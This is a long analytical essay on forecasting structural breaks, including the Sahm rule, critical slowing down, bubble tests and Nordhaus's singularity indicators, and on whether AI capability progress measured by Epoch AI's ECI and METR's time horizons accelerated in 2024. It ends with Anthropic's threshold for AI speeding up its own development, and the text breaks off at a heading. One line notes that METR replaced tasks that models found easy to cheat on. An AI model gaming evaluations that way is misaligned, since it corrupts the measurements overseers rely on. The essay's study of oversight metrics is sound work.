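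The Sahm rule can miss a slow rise in unemployment because it looks back only 12 months. If unemployment rises by 0.04 points a month, the indicator never gets above 0.48, just short of the 0.5 that triggers the rule. Unemployment could go from 4% to almost 6% in four years without triggering it. This weakness has mattered little in the past because recessions usually raise unemployment much faster. But despite its excellent record on recessions, the rule could completely miss a fall in employment caused by AI if the fall was gradual as firms adopted the technology, or if people who couldn't find work stopped looking and no longer counted as unemployed.

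A delay of a few months is therefore close to the best case for detecting an AI-driven turn, and would require employment to fall about as sharply as it does in a recession. For a gradual turn, the productivity record is a better guide, and it suggests a delay of at least a year or two, even with well-chosen extra indicators. False alarms may also be more common than past data suggest. The Sahm rule and Michaillat's method both gave false alarms when the labor market was adjusting to the pandemic in ways it never had before, and large-scale use of AI could disrupt the relationships these methods rely on at least as much.

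## Can a break be predicted before it happens?

To predict a break, a forecaster needs something that changes beforehand, either a cause of the break or a sign that the old pattern is weakening.

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for success:

1. The break has causes that come before it.
2. Information about those causes exists.
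3. The forecaster has the information in time.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. The forecaster has a workable way to choose the right model.
6. The forecast is accurate enough to be useful, and so are its error margins.

They illustrate the conditions with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Researchers later found that the stress behind the undersea earthquake had been measurable, but nobody had the measurements at the time. The wave would have been easier to predict. The Pacific already had tsunami sensors, and once these detect a wave, scientists can calculate quite precisely when and where it will arrive. With similar sensors in the Indian Ocean, they could have warned distant coasts.

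Economic forecasters have done less well. Castle and colleagues admit they have no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting an economic break before it happened. They recommend looking beyond the usual economic data, because the forces that move a series from month to month often differ from those that break it. For instance, British demand for money normally depended on incomes, prices and interest rates, but it shifted after a 1984 law let banks pay interest on checking accounts. Reading the bill would have given forecasters a warning that even perfect data on incomes and prices could not.

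The first three conditions could hold for job losses caused by AI. Firms have to start using AI before it can replace anyone, surveys can measure that use, and use lags well behind what AI could do. The fourth and fifth conditions are doubtful because economists have several models of automation and few past breaks to help them choose between those models. The sixth is the weakest, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts for bank tellers showed.

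A speed-up in AI capability is harder to predict. Outsiders can see data centers being built, but a developer can keep a new training method secret, so outsiders may not meet the third condition. Even the developer may not know how much the method will help.

If a break in one series causes a break in another, predicting the second usually requires predicting the first or spotting it early enough. A forecast of job losses based on a jump in AI capability that has already happened is therefore useful only if jobs respond with a delay. Thresholds are an exception, because an ordinary change in one series can cause a break in another once it crosses a threshold. For example, a bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 fails after its assets fall by 5%. Some jobs may have similar thresholds, such as the point at which a machine can do the last task that still needs a person.

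A trusted forecast can also prevent the break it predicts. Castle and colleagues compare this to repairing a car's brakes, where nobody complains afterwards that the accident never happened. But preventing the break makes the forecaster's record hard to judge.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Some systems have two stable states. A shallow lake, for example, can be clear and full of plants, or murky with few plants. The plants help keep the water clear, so the lake can absorb extra nutrients from farms for years with little visible change. Once nutrients pass a certain level, called the tipping point, the lake turns murky and stays that way even if nutrients later fall somewhat.

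As a system nears a tipping point, the forces that return it to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that it could give early warning in systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets, even if nobody fully understood how those systems worked.

A simple equation shows what to look for:

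x(t) = φ·x(t − 1) + e(t)

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, φ is the share of that distance left after one period, and e is random noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between successive values (the autocorrelation) equals φ, and the variance of x is 1/(1 − φ²).

| φ | Share of a shock left after five periods | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 2.8 |
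| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10.3 |

The shocks are the same size in every row, and x always has an average of zero. But as φ approaches 1, the effects of each shock last longer and accumulate, so both autocorrelation and variance rise before the average moves. At φ = 1, the system no longer recovers from shocks.

In one experiment, researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and compared it with an untouched lake nearby. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The comparison lake makes this good evidence that critical slowing down can give early warning in real ecosystems as well as in simulations.

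The method needs a lot of data. Suppose φ rises from 0.5 in one five-year period to 0.7 in the next. On monthly data, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has only about a 40% chance of detecting the rise. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 16 years of data at each level. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of a major ocean current, calculates that at one stage of the approach to collapse, detecting the rise in autocorrelation would take a window of about 75 years.

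### How often the signals are wrong

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured the error rates on three sets of data: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory, and an Antarctic ice core. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated each model 500 times. They then compared two warning signals. One was a rise in variance, and the other was whether the second model fitted better than the first. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the signals caught these shares of the approaching collapses:

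| Data | Observations | Rising variance | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A signal that appears in 5% of stable systems and 5% of collapsing ones does not help predict collapse. Using rising variance to catch 90% of the collapses would have caused false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable systems. These are best-case figures, because the simulated systems behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Comparing models had a further advantage, because the same models had generated the test data.

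Historical records can make warning signals look more reliable than they are. Autocorrelation rose before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, for example, but researchers chose those periods because an abrupt change had followed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that was not approaching a tipping point and picked out the 266 runs in which it had collapsed by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before these collapses than in randomly chosen runs. To collapse by chance, a population has to take many steps in the same direction, which can look like critical slowing down.

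The examples of textile mills, bank tellers and farm horses have a similar problem, because they are famous only because employment fell. Any warning sign they share might also be common in occupations that kept growing, and we can't know without checking those occupations too.

When breaks are rare, most of the warnings from even a fairly good signal can be wrong. In an experiment on collapsing populations, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* found that a strict threshold caught up to 65% of collapses, with about 10% false positives. If a signal with those rates were used to monitor 1,000 occupations, 20 of which were about to collapse, it would correctly flag 13 and wrongly flag 98, so only about 12% of its warnings would be right.

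Early warning methods have performed poorly on data from real lakes. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plant and animal plankton in nine lakes and classified only four of the 18 groups as having passed a tipping point. They then tested five types of warning method, processing the data to suit each one. The best was right 71% of the time on yearly data, but with a 95% interval of 47% to 87%, it may have been no better than chance. One version of a machine learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the series that had no transition.

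### Breaks that give no such warning

Critical slowing down happens only if a system drifts gradually toward a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings describe three kinds of sudden change that would happen without it. An outside shock can push the system across the threshold. Random fluctuations can do the same, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that changes caused this way may never be detectable in advance. Conditions can also change so quickly that there is no gradual trend to measure.

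Breaks in AI and employment could easily happen without the warning sign of slower recovery from small shocks. A new training method is a sudden external shock from an outside forecaster's point of view. Firms could adopt a new AI system within months, but detecting a slowdown in recovery takes years of monthly data. Some breaks involve no tipping point. In Bessen's model, job growth turns into job loss because demand gradually becomes less responsive to price, which doesn't make the industry recover more slowly from small shocks. AI capability has no normal level to return to, so its speed of recovery can't be measured.

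Warning signals can also appear in systems that have no tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems in which this always happens.

A labor market could have a tipping point if, for instance, layoffs reduced spending enough to cause more layoffs. The most direct evidence that it was nearing that point would be slower recovery from shocks of similar size. But the US has had only 15 recessions since 1929, and they had different causes.

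### Testing for explosive growth

Economists use another kind of test to look for bubbles in asset prices. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the best-known version in 2015. In its simplest form, it fits this equation:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = a + d·y(t − 1) + e(t)

If d is zero, the series is a random walk. If d is positive, the increases get larger as the series rises, as in 100, 110, 121, 133.1, where d is 0.1. The test is called right-tailed because only a large positive result counts as evidence that d is positive. It repeats the calculation for many start and end dates and keeps the highest score, so it can find a bubble that later burst. The threshold is higher to allow for this search, as in the sup-F test.

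The test can detect explosive growth only after it has begun, so it is a form of monitoring. Its signal predicts a crash only if explosive growth tends to end in one, as it often does with asset prices.

The standard thresholds give a 5% false alarm rate for a random walk with little or no steady growth, but AI capability series grow steadily. For a single window, the standard 5% threshold is a score of about −0.08. If the steady growth is large relative to the noise, the score roughly follows a normal distribution centered on zero, so it exceeds that threshold about 53% of the time when nothing has changed. An analyst can correct this by simulating thresholds for a growing series.

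The result also depends on whether the test is run on the raw data or on its logarithm. A quantity that doubles every year is explosive by this definition, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a test on the horizon in minutes should find explosive growth even if the doubling time never changed. A positive result on the logarithm would mean faster-than-exponential growth, which is closer to what people want to know.

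The ECI's 17 record-setting models are too few for this test. Phillips, Shi and Yu's rule for the shortest window gives about eight observations here, so if only the latest three models were growing explosively, at least five older ones would dilute the evidence. The models also came out at irregular intervals, while the equation assumes regular ones. And with so few points, the test can mistake a slope change for explosive growth. This invented series simply switches from growth of 1 per period to growth of 2:

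0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12

The equation gives d = 0.13, with a score of 3.8, far above the single-window threshold. Testing the ECI directly for a change of slope makes more sense.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of an economic singularity, in which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow faster and faster. He argues that this depends mainly on how easily machines and software can replace labor, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, labor remains a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates because capital can produce more capital. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth became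 explosive after about 70 years.

Nordhaus checked six indicators using US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows three of them, along with several new ones, and rates the evidence each month as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong.

| Indicator | Before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
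|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Above 1 | Close to 1, ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Not rising | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Rising | Strong |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising | One strong, two mild |
| Hidden productivity gains, visible outside the computing industries | Rising | Not rising | Not tracked |

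Nordhaus concluded that the singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20% a year, was not near. In his simulation, growth reached that rate when capital's share of income passed 80%. The share was rising by about 0.5 percentage points a year, and at that pace would reach 80% around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to make up 80% of all capital.

These dates are much less reliable than the test results. Nordhaus got them by extending current trends in a straight line, which assumes that the trends will not break. The dates also depend heavily on the elasticity. In a standard version of the model, if quality-adjusted capital per worker grows by 13% a year, capital's share takes about 73 years to rise from 40% to 80% with an elasticity of 1.25, 44 years with 1.5, and 29 years with 2. Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish the real elasticity from 1.

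In July 2026, the lab behind the Stanford tracker rated two of its 12 indicators strong, four mild and six neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Both strong indicators were continuing an old upward trend. The lab compares recent figures with what would be likely if each series had stayed around its 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI can earn a strong rating. This is a reasonable way to measure progress toward a singularity, but it doesn't test whether a trend has broken. Even if 12 unrelated indicators had all stayed around their 2010 levels, there would be a 46% chance of at least one strong rating.

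The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, is more optimistic about productivity than its tracker's results suggest. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that a liftoff was under way. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put 2025 growth at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. In July, the tracker still showed no break in productivity growth.

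Most of these indicators would move only once the transformation was under way. Interest rates and investment might move sooner, because they depend on what people expect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in June and mild in July. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest roughly twice that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, calculates that investment on this scale makes sense if the firms are preparing for a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This is evidence of what the firms expect, but they could be wrong.

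### Causes or symptoms?

The best argument for watching symptoms such as rising variance is that it doesn't require knowing which theory is right, and theories of AI's economic effects disagree on basic points. Nordhaus expected capital to rise relative to output before a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped that indicator because it thinks the ratio would eventually fall. Theories also disagree about how much automation explosive growth would require. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating only 13% of tasks in every sector is enough, because better AI and cheaper computing speed each other up. Someone using that model would expect explosive growth long before capital's share of income reached 80%.

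Still, the case for studying causes is stronger for AI and jobs. Studying causes can warn of breaks that have no statistical symptoms, and it helps forecasters choose which data to collect. The symptoms that theory predicts before tipping points have a poor record even in lakes, which have been central to tipping-point research, and there is little reason to expect them before a break in AI progress. Volcanologists have likewise moved from recognizing patterns toward modeling the physics of eruptions, although they still give probabilities rather than exact dates.

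Predictions from causes are weakest on timing, as with the bank tellers, so a forecaster who has identified a likely cause should also monitor the series it would affect. *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend* proposes watching for growing forecast errors that all have the same sign, then adjusting the forecast to the new trend. In its simulations, this took only two or three periods to work when the trend changed suddenly, which is too late to count as prediction but could still be early enough to act on.

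## Did AI capability progress speed up in 2024?

AI capability progress very probably sped up in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. Both main measures of AI capability have risen faster since some point that year than before, and the faster pace has lasted about two years. The date and size of the change are much less certain, and part of the measured change may come from how the two measures work.

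### How the ECI works

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models all score near 0% on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models (they "saturate") within a few years or even months. To get a longer series, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

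σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, which becomes its ECI score, and b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with θ = b should score 50%. The slope a determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

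We can use the formula to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the first test, and a new model scores 88% on the second. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the first and 50% on the second. With this slope, a score of 88% means a model is 20 points above the test's difficulty. The third model is therefore 20 points above the old one, and the new model is 20 points above the third, so the new model is 40 points above the old one.

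*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation uses no release dates, so nothing in it forces progress to look steady or to speed up. The units are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

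### How the time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where too few people succeed, an expert's estimate replaces it.
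2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. A logistic curve relates the model's success rate to task length.

If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α = 5 and β = 1, for example, the horizon is 32 minutes, and the model should succeed on 73% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of 64-minute tasks.

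The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. It also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The evidence for a break

These are some of the figures Epoch AI used to date the change, with time horizons from METR's original set of tasks:

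| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127 | 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 289 minutes |

The best-fitting pair of lines for the ECI rises 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval: 1.3 to 3.1). Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's series, starting in October 2024.

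The statistical evidence for the ECI break is moderate. The BIC fell from 50.4 for one line to 47.0 for two. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, and two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This percentage reflects how much the result depends on particular models, but it isn't a false alarm rate. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the same search would find an improvement this large in about 4% of series with no break, if the errors were independent.

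They probably aren't independent. The record rose from 104 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year, then by only 1.5 points in the 13 months before the estimated break. The old rate of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a fast period and a slow one, and the new rate is no faster than that earlier fast period. The earliest scores are very uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 27 points for the first model, so the early rise may have been less steep. Even so, 8.3 points a year is a doubtful baseline for forecasts, because progress wasn't steady over the period it covers.

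GPT-4 also strongly affects the comparison between reasoning models and the others. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning starts with GPT-4 and rises by 6.4 points a year, compared with 14.2 for reasoning models. Without GPT-4, the line through the other nine models in the same table rises by 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the two slopes drops from 2.2 to 1.3. Progress apparently picked up in early 2024 among models without reasoning too, which fits a breakpoint in April better than one in September.

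The date is uncertain in METR's series as well. An analyst on the forum LessWrong removed a random fifth of the record-setting models, estimated the breakpoint again, and repeated this a few thousand times:

| Percentile | Estimated breakpoint |
|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 (start of January 2023) |
| 25th | 2024.14 (late February 2024) |
| 50th | 2024.31 (late April 2024) |
| 75th | 2024.35 (early May 2024) |
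| 95th | 2024.36 (mid-May 2024) |

This range leaves out October 2024, the date Epoch AI found for METR's data, and its late end is less precise than it appears. Removing only a fifth of the models at a time leaves the samples very similar to one another, which makes the range too narrow. For a well-behaved estimate, the true spread would be about twice as wide, but breakpoint estimates are not well behaved, so that factor may not apply. Both analyses find that METR's trend steepened in 2024, but they don't establish whether this happened before or after the first reasoning models came out.

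### Eight curves and four measures

Progress might instead have been speeding up gradually all along, with no breakpoint to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared these possibilities on four measures:

- the ECI, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

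For each measure, the study fitted eight curves:

| Curve | What it implies |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant progress |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A possible jump and a new slope |
| A line with at most one breakpoint | A slope change, if BIC favors one |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration at a rate set by the data |
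| Exponential | Growth in proportion to progress so far |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite capability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so the study used expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early data only, measured its errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for METR's series. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each window.

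The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. In the first, they used only record-setting models, and in the second, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For the other two, they converted the records into daily figures, either by holding the last record constant or by drawing a line to the next one. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

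Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts for the ECI, METR's series and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. To decide which curves were close to the best, the study removed one observation (or a tenth of the daily data) at a time and checked whether the ranking changed. This is a sensible check of stability, but not a significance test.

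This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, because each curve was tested on models it had not been fitted to. But the curves themselves were chosen with hindsight. In June 2024, no forecaster outside the labs would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models, since the first ones came out three months later. The validation supports the claim that a speed-up happened, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it.

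On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions labs have recently trained for. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones during training. Progress may have sped up less in other areas. However, the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break.

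### Would the method have caught it?

Epoch AI also tested how quickly the ECI could reveal a speed-up. The researchers simulated a series of models in which ability began to rise faster on a known date, gave the models scores on simulated benchmarks, and estimated their abilities from the scores alone. They then fitted two lines to the estimated abilities of the best models and counted a speed-up as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

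When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold speed-up took nearly as long to detect as a doubling.

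The method detects speed-ups quickly, but its false alarm rate is very high. When nothing had changed, it still signaled a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that progress had sped up, a signal would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real speed-up. Epoch AI therefore recommends using the method to flag cases for further investigation, and suggests that techniques from sequential testing might do better.

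On real data, the same method put the breakpoint in April 2024 and the slope ratio at 1.95. The threshold was 2, so the method would not have signaled the speed-up even with more than a year of later data.

People noticed the change slowly. According to Epoch AI, METR's original report in March 2025, 11 months after the April 2024 breakpoint, identified a possible shortening of the doubling time in 2024 from seven months to four. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. A careful observer could see the change by then, but the 2024 doubling time alone was only slightly shorter than the historical one.

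Uncertainty about the new trend also affected forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The longer-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case progress had recently sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too conservative.

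### How much could come from the yardstick?

METR's own revisions show how much the choice of tasks matters. In January 2026, it replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. Here are the doubling times before and after:

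| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks made growth since 2023 look 26% faster, although the models were largely the same. That is more than half of the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI found in METR's series. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The first row hardly changes, partly because METR did not retest pre-2023 models and used their old results in both columns. Joining results from different tasks in this way could create a break in the series where they meet.

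But the revision changed the estimated growth rate much more than the estimated acceleration. Growth since 2024 was about 1.5 times as fast as growth since 2023 on both sets of tasks. So the exact doubling time in days is unreliable, but the finding that growth has been faster recently held up when the tasks changed substantially.

Statistical mistakes have had smaller effects. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The error had inflated recent results by up to 20%, and correcting it lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12. With horizons doubling every four months, 20% is about one month of progress. An error of that size matters when comparing two new models but hardly affects a trend over several years.

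Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for this. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. An error that gets larger for longer tasks would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should. The data needed to test this are not public.

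### Easy minutes and hard minutes

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) challenges the 2024 date more directly. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

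The best models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024. Between April and October, the longest horizon among new models rose from 7 to 30 minutes on the original tasks. Steady progress in ability would have looked like a sudden acceleration over this stretch, so the exact date of the break in METR's series is not very reliable.

The easy stretch can't explain the growth that followed, which was all in the harder range beyond 30 minutes. From o1 in December 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon grew from 39 minutes to 289, doubling about every four months, compared with METR's long-run average of about seven months. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

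The ECI's scale has a similar problem, and there is no equivalent of human time to check it against. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit like the degree, which always represents the same change in temperature. If so, claims that progress is accelerating or slowing have no firm meaning. The ECI break would disappear if each point above about 128 represented only 54% as much real improvement as a point below it. The formula treats all points as equal to make the calculation work, but no one has measured whether they are.

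Changing the scale can alter the slopes but not the order of the models. In September 2024, the small reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6. No model without reasoning reached that level until February 2025, when GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. Reasoning therefore put the frontier about five months ahead, whatever the scale. This is good evidence of a jump, but the claim that progress has also been faster ever since depends more on the units.

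The measures also overlap. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is part of both the ECI and the separate mathematics index, and WeirdML is also part of the ECI. Epoch AI found that the ECI's underlying scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. This is reassuring if both measure general ability, but anything that improved scores on checkable coding and mathematics problems would also raise both, even if it did little for other kinds of work. A speed-up in all three measures is therefore stronger evidence than a speed-up in one, but much weaker evidence than three independent tests would provide.

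### Where both measures stand in late 2026

On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an ECI score of 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, so a model's score can differ by two points between analyses.

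The faster rate has held on this measure. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, gives 167 for the date of Mantell and Stewart's report, with a 90% interval from 164 to 173. If the rate of progress had doubled again at the start of 2026, the line would have reached about 179. A doubling in July would have brought it only to about 172, which is much harder to rule out because it falls within the interval.

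There is little sign of gradual acceleration since 2024 either. The record rose by about 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the speed-up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year had followed a smooth quadratic curve, the second rate should have been about 3 points a year higher than the first. Errors of a point or two in the scores could mask that difference, so the two rates are only weak evidence for a straight line.

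No model set a new record between 9 June and 1 September 2026, and by then the best score was almost 3 points below the trend line. The next generation of models brought the record back to about the trend line, so a monitor could easily have mistaken the temporary gap for the start of a slowdown.

METR's measure became unreliable for a while, partly because only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model succeeded on three of five such tasks, its true success rate at that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR reported that people had completed timed runs of only five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Cotra reported that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. In May 2026, when it added an early version of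 Claude Mythos, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published results from a longer and more varied set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That matches the earlier results fairly well, since going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 to a 40-hour week took just under three doublings in less than a year. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them can't show whether the pace has changed slightly.

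The new tasks also include work that is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgment lags behind their coding, but not whether it is improving faster than before. Testing for a break would require scores from before 2024 on the same kind of task, and most long series cover code and mathematics.

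## Can a change of slope show that AI is accelerating its own development?

A change of slope can show that a developer's models are improving faster, but not that AI is the reason. Anthropic has used one as evidence in its safety decisions since April 2026, because it wants early warning of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

### What the threshold asks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the most serious risks from its models, includes a threshold for automated research. A model can cross it in two ways:

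1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Roughly speaking, two years of progress would fit into one.

Under the second condition, Anthropic counts a doubling of the pace only if AI caused it, since more staff or computing power could have the same effect. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document Anthropic published with that model, therefore uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. Anthropic reasons that if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. A speedup would still have to be investigated to find its cause.

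The first half of that reasoning has a gap, because AI could speed up its own development without changing the slope. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI, progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7. AI that doubled the pace would keep it at 14. This may already be happening in part. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the use of recent models as a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

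### How the slope ratio works

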